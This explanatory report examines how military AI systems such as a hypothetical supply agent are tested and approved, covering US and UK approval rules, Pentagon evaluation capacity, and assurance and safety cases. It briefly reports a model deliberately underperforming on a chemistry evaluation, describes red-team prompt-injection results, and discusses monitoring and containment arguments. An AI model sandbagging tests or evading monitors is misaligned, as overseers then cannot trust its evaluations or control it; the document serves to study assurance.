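Public evidence is thinner for collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed fighters that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed jets. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described plans for an exercise called Emerald Flag to test how the aircraft work with crewed forces. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind, software from the company Shield AI, had flown several of the aircraft in formation and carried out tactics against enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reported that four of the aircraft have taken part in their largest evaluations so far.

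These are real advances in what the aircraft can do, but a first success does not show how often later attempts will work. Judging that would require knowing the number of attempts, the test conditions, and how often a person had to intervene. DOT&E's report on fiscal year 2025 has no chapter on the aircraft, so it provides no independent account of this information.

Falcon Peak 26.2, a month-long series of counter-drone trials that ended in September 2026, had a better basis for comparing products. Vincent (2026), in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak*, reports that the Pentagon had published common test standards earlier in the year, so testers measured every product the same way. JIATF-401, the task force that coordinates the military's counter-drone work, will share the results with the armed services and other federal agencies but has not promised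 to publish them. Falcon Peak tested counter-drone equipment in general, so even full results might reveal little about the AI inside it.

The task force also uses AI agents to search the test data and rank products for purchase. Its director gave the example of asking for a radar under $15,000 that can detect small drones between one and four kilometres away, from everything tested in the past ten years. But the common standards are less than a year old, so a ten-year ranking would mix results that testers may have measured differently. The officer reading the ranking would need to notice this. The task force could test how often officers notice such problems by planting a few faulty rankings among the real ones.

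## How evidence leads to approval to field a military system

After the trial, the supply agent's testers have a report on how the agent and its officers performed. Several officials make separate approval decisions, each about one kind of risk, and no Pentagon office certifies military AI based on such a report. A system can receive every approval it needs and still do its job badly.

### Five separate decisions

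| Decision | Main rules | Who decides | Evidence wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | MIL-STD-882E | The programme manager for lower risks, more senior officials for higher ones | Hazard analysis, plus software analysis and tests scaled to the danger |
| Airworthiness | DoD Directive 5030.61, MIL-HDBK-516C | The airworthiness authority of the service that flies the aircraft | Compliance with engineering criteria for one configuration and its flight limits |
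| Cybersecurity | DoD Instruction 8510.01 | An authorising official | An assessment of security controls and a list of unfixed weaknesses |
| Weapons law | DoD Directives 5000.01 and 2311.01 | Military lawyers | The weapon's design, intended use and tested effects |
| Autonomous weapons | DoD Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding | Realistic tests, verification and validation, and a legal review |

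The Pentagon revises these documents separately, so a programme needs to confirm which editions apply to it before planning its tests. MIL-STD-882E dates from 2012 and was amended in 2023. The airworthiness handbook dates from 2014, the cybersecurity instruction from 2022 and the directive on autonomous weapons from January 2023. In September 2025 the department announced a new cybersecurity scheme that relies more on continuous monitoring.

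For most equipment, safety engineers rate a hazard by its severity and probability. Past data rarely give a usable failure probability for software, so under MIL-STD-882E engineers instead combine severity with the amount of control the software has.

| Control category | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | An agent runs a fuel pump and nothing can step in before a spill |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An agent runs the pump, but an independent cut-off has time to act |
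| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | An agent proposes pumping, an operator must start it, and there are several independent cut-offs |
| 4. Influential | An agent drafts an order for blood, and an officer decides |
| 5. No safety impact | An agent drafts an order for stationery |

If a failure could kill someone, category 1 software needs in-depth safety tests and analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code. For category 4 software, engineers can skip the analysis of design and code. This is a big difference for a language model, because reading its code reveals very little about what it will do.

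A developer therefore has a good reason to add a human approver and argue for category 4. The soundness of that argument depends on how well the approver catches errors. In the supply agent's trial, officers under a heavy workload missed about a third of the wrong drafts. If officers approve nearly everything, the agent has more control in practice than its category implies, so the safety engineers need the trial results too.

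The standard requires someone of sufficient rank to accept the risk that remains. If that risk is serious or high, a representative of the users must agree before it is accepted. The standard doesn't set a level of risk above which a system is banned.

Airworthiness rules cover uncrewed aircraft as well as crewed ones. In an aircraft like the X-62A, a conventional safety system can disconnect the learned controller, and the airworthiness authority already knows how to assess that kind of system. An aircraft that depended on the learned controller to stay within its limits would be much harder to approve.

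The cybersecurity official can grant an authorisation to operate (ATO), grant it with conditions, or refuse it. Red-team results on prompt injection help with this decision because the official is judging whether outsiders could steal data, tamper with the system or shut it down. The official doesn't need to know whether the agent picks sensible substitute parts.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether any specific rule bans it. Test results matter most for the second question, since a weapon that can't be aimed at a military target is unlawful however careful its users are. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to review new weapons. The United States never joined that protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires a review.

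### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve each attack.

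The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the one before fielding. They want evidence that the weapon will work as intended against an enemy who adapts, and that it will break off an attack or ask an operator for input if it can't stay within the limits its commander set.

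Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

The definitions are disputed. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for an update. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a committee vote doesn't change the directive.

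### Which decisions the supply agent would face

The supply agent needs a cybersecurity authorisation because it runs on a military network. It also needs a system safety assessment if a wrong order could hurt someone, such as an order for blood or ammunition. It doesn't fly, so no airworthiness authority would assess it. It isn't a weapon and doesn't select targets, so it would not need a weapons review or a senior review.

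The one approval the agent is certain to need is therefore about security, and an authorising official could correctly grant it even if the agent sends the wrong tyres to every depot.

An agent can also be used much closer to combat without requiring the senior review. Kane and Chaudhry report that during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude through a targeting platform to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. As long as people choose which targets to attack, such a tool would probably fall outside the directive's definition. That rate is about one target every 86 seconds. Many officers can share the work, but as with the supply agent, evidence is needed of how often they catch a bad recommendation at that pace.

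### What an operational test report can compel

Section 4171 of Title 10 requires the Pentagon's largest programmes to finish initial operational testing before they go into full production. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve the test plan, and the director's report must reach the secretary and the defence committees in Congress before the department decides on full production. If the department wants to field the system before that decision, the director has to report on what the tests have shown so far.

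The law can require a test, a delay and a report, but it doesn't require anyone to fix the problems the testers find. The secretary can still buy a system that the director has judged ineffective. The report's influence comes largely through Congress, which can withhold money.

The supply agent would almost certainly be too small to fall under these provisions unless the director chose to oversee it, and the Pentagon's AI test manual doesn't cover it either. Whether the trial results matter would then depend mostly on the service that owns the agent and the commander who receives it.

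A commander could still learn a lot from the report without a simple yes or no. Based on the trial results, the commander could, for example, limit each officer to 50 drafts an hour and require a second check after a network outage. A cybersecurity authorisation alone would not have produced these conditions.

### The British approach

Britain also handles safety, security and weapons law through separate processes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, adds common rules for AI. They cover logistics planning tools and language models, so they would apply to a British supply agent. The ministry excludes common office software if the risk from its output is low.

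Each use of AI needs a risk rating that determines who must approve it.

| Ethical risk after safeguards | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible, such as the Army, which can delegate |

The rating assumes that safeguards are "in place and working as intended". A team that counts on supply officers to catch wrong drafts, for example, might rate the risk as minor and keep the decision local. If busy officers miss a third of those drafts, the rating is too low. Someone should therefore test the safeguards before the team settles the rating.

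Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects have proper assurance. All have now done so, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organisation's executive board must send an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the same senior civil servant who approves severe risks.

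The British rules rely more explicitly on argument than the American ones. Risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate, and the confidence they require should match the harm a failure could do. The UK Ministry of Defence wants developers to show that their verification and validation were sufficient, for example by reporting how much of the intended operating environment the tests covered. For AI that replaces people or older technology, a team can argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. The supply agent's team would need results from clerks doing the same work by hand to make that argument.

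A supplier that builds on someone else's software must argue compellingly that doing so has not undermined confidence in the product. This would be hard for a supplier whose agent runs on another company's language model, because the supplier may never have seen the model's training data. If the assurance is too uncertain, the ministry forbids using AI for the task. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, units must stop using it until the right officials have reviewed it.

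It is harder to judge how strictly the ministry applies these rules. Its cover note describes them as an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were unfinished in 2024. Projects that can't meet a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The rules set no numerical pass marks, so two risk owners could reach different decisions from the same trial.

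Britain is also trying to buy AI faster. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) describes a three-month procurement route for software and AI that opened in April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award.

In late 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Even if the board finishes it, each country would still decide whether to field a system, and Britain applies its own legal and ethical rules to AI it gets from allies.

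### The case for moving faster

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued in January, treats military AI as a race that rewards whoever learns and adapts fastest. It directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to work with suppliers so that units can have the latest models within 30 days of public release. Meeting this 30-day target is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models.

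Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He said models are improving so quickly that forces relying on one that is months or years old would be at a disadvantage. He also wants units to try new tools in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

The strategy lists testing, certification and cybersecurity authorisations among the "blockers" that slow fielding. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, oversees a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements that are not in statute and escalate other delays. Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks in their own right, in remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Michael has argued that the department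 historically deployed too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026).

Much of this is reasonable. Delay harms people too, such as a unit that runs out of ammunition because clerks are still processing requests by hand. Newer models can also be safer. Claude Opus 5 was less vulnerable to prompt injection than its predecessor, which a long approval process would have kept in service. Field use can reveal problems that no test team thought to look for.

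The strategy also sensibly calls for offices to accept one another's cybersecurity approvals more readily, which avoids repeating the same checks on the same software. This works only for the parts that stay the same, and a second depot may give the agent different permissions.

The board can't waive the law of war or the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes, but much of the rest, including MIL-STD-882E and the AI test manual, is based on department policy. The unclassified strategy doesn't specify what evidence the board needs before waiving a requirement, or require it to publish its waivers. The strategy calls for monthly figures on deployment speed and for measures of use and effect on missions, but not for error rates or measures of test adequacy.

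### The case that evaluation has not kept pace

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago, but they criticize the Pentagon for removing them without adding the staff, facilities and policy needed to evaluate the systems this let in. On 1 May, for example, the department increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but did not expand its evaluation workforce, test infrastructure or legal capacity to match.

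They make the same criticism of a presidential memorandum signed on 5 June. The memorandum named assurance as one of four pillars and again called for new models within a month, but it made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not explained their status. The missed deadline supports their view that removing rules is not enough to get AI into use, though the delay may have other causes.

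Thirty days may be enough to test a supply agent. By the earlier estimate, 100 copies could complete 300,000 automated runs in three weeks. Testers could also run the 64 one-hour sessions with officers in that time, if the simulated depot, the new requests, the planted errors and the officers were ready beforehand. Testers who started from nothing would probably spend the whole month preparing. Access to a model before its public release would also help.

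The 30-day goal is therefore much more defensible with a permanent test team. Kane and Chaudhry have the better argument here, because the strategy sets a deadline for fielding new models but doesn't provide for the capacity to test them by then.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The office that oversees operational testing (DOT&E) has shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts.

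| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber team is nearly back to its old size, while the land warfare team has about a quarter of its former posts. The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but there are still more programmes per civilian post than before, about 3.8 compared with 3.0. This ratio is crude because it includes administrative posts and leaves out military staff and contractors.

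GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced how widely and deeply DOT&E can oversee tests. Staff reported having more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff also worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational and live fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee programmes that use this route.

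Staff told GAO that the cuts raise the risk of units receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. This is good evidence that the office has lost capacity, but it doesn't prove that the Pentagon has fielded an unsafe system as a result. To show that, investigators would need to find a specific defect that reached a unit and establish that the office would probably have caught it without the cuts.

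The number of reported defects won't settle the question either, because a smaller office will tend to document fewer problems even if the weapons are no better, much as a grader that misses failures makes an agent look safer. Reports from units in the field, collected independently of DOT&E, would be a better check.

### Ten AI uses and a small oversight team

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the main armed services, about one use of AI each. These uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

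EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, while three didn't know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles. However, nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

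In Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and the Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. An official would need that information to decide whether to accept a model's risks.

Ten hand-picked uses can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 by February 2026 and probably had more. GAO also ran the survey in summer 2025, before the January strategy, so the answers can't show its effects. Not identifying a risk is also different from causing harm. But it is worrying if the official responsible for a system doesn't know whether anyone will monitor it.

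The central team had little capacity to help. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the team had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four organisations told GAO that during this gap they had faced problems that collaboration would have helped to solve. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

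Since August 2025, the team's parent organization, the Chief Digital and AI Office, has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also runs the Barrier Removal Board. This could help officials remove duplicate checks, though it could also make it harder for the team to defend a slow but necessary test.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the team's staffing needs. The department agreed to both, although its officials had earlier told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring. GAO still lists both recommendations as open.

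## How an assurance case for a learned component is built

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a stated claim about a system in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case; nuclear power and aviation both use them. An official deciding whether the supply agent may go live might receive a proof about its approval gate, the results of 2,000 runs, a red-team report and the findings of a trial with officers. The official would also need an assurance case to explain how these documents relate to one another and to the decision.

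### Claims, strategies and evidence

Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a kind of diagram that gives each part of the argument its own shape.

| Part | Shape | For the supply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rectangle | No order leaves without an officer's approval |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | "Approval" covers the exact contents of one order |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Deal in turn with each way an order could leave |
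| Sub-claim | Rectangle under the strategy | The release service refuses orders without a valid token |
| Evidence | Circle | The proof about the release service |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Only the approval service holds the secret key |
| Unfinished claim | Rectangle with a diamond below it | Nobody has yet checked the older ordering system |

Arrows lead from each claim down to whatever supports it, so a reader can start at the top claim and follow them to the evidence.

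The strategy is the part people most easily leave out. Someone who puts "2,000 clean runs" directly under "no order leaves without approval" hasn't explained why the runs apply to the depots, for example because the test requests resemble real ones. When each reason has its own box, a sceptical reader can point to the one they don't believe. But the notation can't check whether the contents of a box are true, and a tidy diagram can make a weak argument look better than it is.

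### The York method, and a car that brakes for pedestrians

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe the University of York's method for assuring learned components in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks that a team fills in with its own requirements and results.

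*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, a driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and in a deliberately easy setting, with a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The case still consisted of 34 documents, datasets and other items. The team published the code, 185 GB of data and the whole argument, so outsiders can check it.

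In SMIRK, radar first detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that are unlike the training data. If the first network detects a pedestrian, the anomaly detector accepts the image, and a simple plausibility check finds nothing absurd, the car brakes as hard as it can.

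### From hazards to numbers

Scoping sets the top claim, which is that the learned component meets its assigned safety requirements in its intended environment. The evidence at this stage is a hazard analysis and descriptions of the system and its surroundings. The case assumes that the requirements are the right ones, because that has to be shown in the safety case for the whole system.

For SMIRK, the analysis found two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't one, which the team calls ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake in that case, while they can do nothing about ghost braking.

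In the requirements stage, the team turns hazards into measurable targets and claims that the targets still capture those hazards, usually citing expert review and simulation as evidence. Hawkins and colleagues require targets for robustness as well as ordinary performance, so SMIRK has to recognise upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. Its numerical targets include detecting pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and missing no more than 7% of those within 50 metres.

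The 93% figure came from a worked example in the York guidance. Borg and colleagues checked it in a feasibility study and again in system tests, which is more than many teams would do. But showing that a system can reach 93% doesn't establish that 93% is safe enough, and a critic of the case could reasonably challenge this point first.

### Data and training

The claim about data is that they are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate enough for a model to learn the requirements. The evidence is a set of written data requirements, a justification for them, a log of how the team produced the data, and checks on the data themselves. AMLAS requires three separate datasets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one, which the developers never see, for verification.

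SMIRK's team generated its data with eight simulated people, each walking or running through 616 scenarios. The development data contained a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual. A child and a male road worker appeared only in the verification data. This split is demanding because the model has to recognise people who were not in the development data. A weakness of the data is that it contained very few objects other than pedestrians, because nothing appears on a simulated road unless someone scripts it.

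In the model-learning stage, the developers claim that they chose a suitable type of model and trained it appropriately, and they support this with a development log and their test results. On 139,526 test images, SMIRK's detector met all its targets except the one for false detections within 80 metres, where it produced 0.42 per 100 images against a limit of 0.1. Adding the anomaly detector reduced that rate to 0.012.

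### Verification, and what the average concealed

Verification supports the claim that the model satisfies each safety requirement on inputs that were not used in development. People sufficiently independent of the developers must check every requirement with at least one test or formal proof. For example, engineers from a different company tested SMIRK on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
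|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone again exceeded the limit on false detections, and adding the anomaly detector again brought the system within it. But this also made the system miss nearly 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, and the table supports that conclusion.

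The limit in the last row doesn't match the list of requirements, which requires 99% of five-image sequences to be free of repeated misses. That would make the limit 1%. The finished component's rate of 2.3% therefore fails the requirement, although it is within the limit given in the results.

The extra misses were also unevenly spread. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 of them, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of those were images of the road worker. The development data contained nobody dressed like him, so the detector probably classified him as an anomaly. Since each simulated person went through the same scenarios, his miss rate within 50 metres was roughly 8 or 9%, over the 7% limit. The team singled out children as the hardest group and showed that detection of children met the limits. Detection of the road worker apparently did not, and road workers are more likely than most people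 to be standing in a road.

SMIRK is still a useful example because the team published its requirements and counts side by side, so anyone can find these problems. Few safety cases can be checked this way.

The metrics also count a detection as false if the box that the network draws overlaps too little with the pedestrian's true position. Many of SMIRK's remaining false detections were of distant children with badly drawn boxes, and braking for a child is correct. The rate of false detections is therefore only loosely related to ghost braking, the hazard it is supposed to control.

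### Deployment

For deployment, a team has to support the claims that the component still meets its requirements inside the complete system and that it will continue to meet them in use. Integration tests support the first claim. The second requires a log of expected errors, monitoring to detect them, and a safe response when they occur.

SMIRK's engineers listed 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, angle and appearance, and chose 25 that together covered every pair of settings. The car braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car doing 16 metres per second, which hit her almost at full speed. In the second, braking cut the speed at impact from 11 to about 3 metres per second. These two collisions suggest a limit on braking at short range more than a fault in the network.

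The car never braked for a cone, cube or other simple shape in 13 further scenarios, each repeated once with slightly altered numbers. By the arithmetic for clean runs, 26 successes are compatible with a ghost-braking rate of up to 11%, so most of the support for the claim about ghost braking has to come from the image tests. The engineers also found that the anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off within 10 metres and recorded this in the log.

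### Where the method strains for a bought model

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that a developer trains once on labelled examples. The supply agent's organisation rents a general-purpose language model over the internet, so it can't do most of the work in two of AMLAS's six stages. It can't write requirements for training data that the supplier has already chosen and won't show, and it has no log of the model's development. Testers also can't be sure that their test data is separate from the training data unless they write new requests after training has ended.

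Dstl distinguishes process-based assurance, which is based on how developers built a product, from product-based assurance, which comes largely from testing the finished product. An assurance case normally uses both, but a case for a rented model relies almost entirely on product-based assurance. The supplier's track record gives only limited process-based support.

This loss matters less for a requirement that testers can check thoroughly. In the York patterns, tests or proofs support the claim that the model meets a requirement, while the arguments about data and training give readers more confidence in that support. Without those arguments, the test results are still evidence, but readers have less reason to trust them. The loss is a serious problem for rare failures that tests are unlikely to catch.

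The supply agent also has several tasks, whereas SMIRK's detector performs one task on one image. The agent reads requests, queries databases, interprets delivery notes and chooses substitutes. Each task can go wrong in ways that depend on the others, so there is no clear point at which a list of the agent's requirements is complete.

Some requirements can't be fully written down. For SMIRK, "identify the pedestrian correctly" became a rule that a box may be at most 10% larger than it needs to be. Nobody has a similar rule for "choose a sensible substitute". Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they can specify a "semantic gap", and accept that it is very hard to close in an open setting. They were thinking of tasks such as driving, but the problem is at least as bad for an agent that takes instructions in everyday language.

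Scoping helps with some of this, because engineers can require less of a learned component when a conventional one provides a safeguard. The release service can enforce the approval rule entirely, so that claim doesn't depend on the language model. Engineers can also count on human oversight if they allow for automation bias. No conventional component can take over the choice of substitutes, so the officer is the only safeguard there.

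### Arguing from the whole system

York researchers later published a companion method called SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), which starts from the system's operating environment. Engineers describe that environment, look for situations where the system's decisions could be dangerous, and define how it should operate safely in them. They derive requirements for the design and its parts only after these steps. They must also argue that the system will stay safe if it leaves the conditions they planned for. AMLAS covers any learned component within that larger argument.

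An organisation using SACE for the supply agent would consider a network failure halfway through an approval, or a shortage that triples the number of substitutions, long before it assessed the model's accuracy. This approach suits an agent whose model cannot be inspected, because much of the argument concerns things the organisation controls.

In 2025 Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at York proposed a wider framework, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. A balanced case addresses matters such as privacy and fairness as well as physical safety. An integrated case connects the technical argument to the social and ethical ones, and a grounded case follows established safety practice, such as requiring more evidence where the risk is greater. Habli's team meant the framework to cover general-purpose models as well as narrow ones. An organisation can use a wider argument to identify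 what evidence it lacks about a rented model, but not to obtain that evidence.

### A proposal for the Pentagon

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (April 2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and two research organisations, propose building American military approvals around assurance cases. They give every system the same top-level claim: within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. A programme prepares for assurance, establishes it and then maintains it. A system counts as assured only when its stakeholders have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case for it.

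The phrase "intended outcomes" makes this claim broader than any separate approval for safety, security or weapons law, so a cybersecurity authorisation alone could not support it.

Kapusta and colleagues also explain how separate reviews can miss a fault that neither covers. A security team might test a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both might overlook the possibility that a pattern stuck to a wall, designed to fool the robot's vision, could make it swerve into someone. In a single assurance case, the claim that the robot moves safely would need support from both groups, which would make the gap easier to see.

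The framework's proponents expect it to speed up fielding, because developers would know what they had to show and could reuse existing safety and security documents. That is plausible, but the framework lets developers choose their risk-assessment methods, and its templates and worked examples were not yet available, so two programmes could write very different cases for the same claim.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

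The problem is harder for developers of the most capable models, because their models have no fixed setting either. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments such a developer could make into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it, or that the model is trustworthy and would not cause it even if it could. The fourth kind, for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned people's trust.

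An inability argument is the simplest where it works, since a model that can't find security flaws can't use them. But a model may deliberately score badly, as OpenAI's o3 did in the chemistry test, and a more capable successor can suddenly invalidate the argument. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could no longer argue inability, so the case for releasing the model had to depend on safeguards and on the model's conduct.

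An inability argument for the supply agent can rely on the agent's permissions, and a more capable model doesn't weaken that argument unless it finds a way around them.

Clymer and colleagues described 16 specific arguments and rated each for how soon developers could use it, how much confidence it could give and how well it would work for very powerful systems. Three came out best overall:

- monitoring what the model does
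- relying on reasoning that the model has to write out
- testing comparison systems that are at least as likely to misbehave

None got full marks on all three ratings. The argument from written reasoning has since become harder to make, because models such as GPT-6 Astra can now solve hard problems without writing anything down. A clean written record is therefore weaker evidence that the model did no harmful planning.

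When nobody can define a pass mark, a team can use other kinds of argument, such as the comparative arguments in the classification from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which base a claim of safety on a comparison. The supply agent's team can't say what share of substitutes should be sensible, but it can test whether officers with the agent send fewer bad ones than clerks working by hand. Fewer bad substitutes would support a claim that the agent is an improvement, but if the clerks were dangerously bad at the job, the result would not support a claim that the agent is safe.

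### How developers use safety cases now

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), work by Clymer's team and a related paper by Buhl and colleagues shaped much of the later work on safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to this work where their safety frameworks include safety cases. AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have published templates and sketches, including an argument that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks and a case based on controlling a model that might misbehave.

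OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

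OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. The company has now introduced safety cases, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

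A case for a training run has to rest largely on safeguards, because the model doesn't exist yet and nobody can test its abilities or conduct. The 35-second figure is useful because engineers can measure it before the run begins. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what a model could do in that time, which is hard to know.

Much of what developers and AISI have published consists of guidelines, templates and sketches. These help others write cases, but they don't let an outsider check a particular model's case the way anyone can check SMIRK's.

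### A case for the supply agent

Suppose the team wants to argue that the supply agent causes no unapproved transport order. A short case could look like this:

- **Claim:** In service at the live depots, the current version of the agent causes no transport order to leave without an officer's approval.
- **Context:** Approval applies to the exact contents of one order. The claim covers the listed depots and this version of the software.
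- **Assumption:** Only the approval service holds the key that signs tokens.
- **Strategy:** Follow an order from the agent to the depot and deal with each point at which it could escape approval.
- **Gate:** The release service sends an order only with a valid, unused token.
- **Token:** A token exists only if an officer approved that order.
- **Routes:** The agent has no other way to get an order to a depot.

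The team has four pieces of evidence to attach.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the approval gate | The gate claim, whatever the model's output | Whether the running software matches the design |
| 2,000 clean runs | A rate of logged unapproved releases below 0.15%, or 1.5% if results cluster by scenario | Orders edited after approval, and orders missing from the log |
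| Red-team findings | Attackers can get wrong fuel orders onto the approval screen | Whether anyone could get past the screen |
| Operator trial | Officers can use the approval screen in realistic conditions | Whether busy officers read what they approve |

The proof provides most of the assurance. The 2,000 runs add less than one might expect from so many, because a run tests the gate only if the model tries to release an order. Tests in which a stand-in for the model deliberately calls the release service without a token better support the claim that the software matches the design.

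The red team succeeded in 300 of 3,000 attempts, so the assurance case should not depend on the model behaving well, and it doesn't need to. The red team was only trying to reach the approval screen, so its failure to get any further would be little evidence that attackers can't.

The trial has limited relevance to the token claim. An officer who approves an order without reading it has still approved it, so the top claim could be true even if many wrong orders left the depots. In the trial, officers under a heavy workload missed about a third of the wrong drafts. That figure belongs in a separate case about wrong orders, where it would probably be the central problem.

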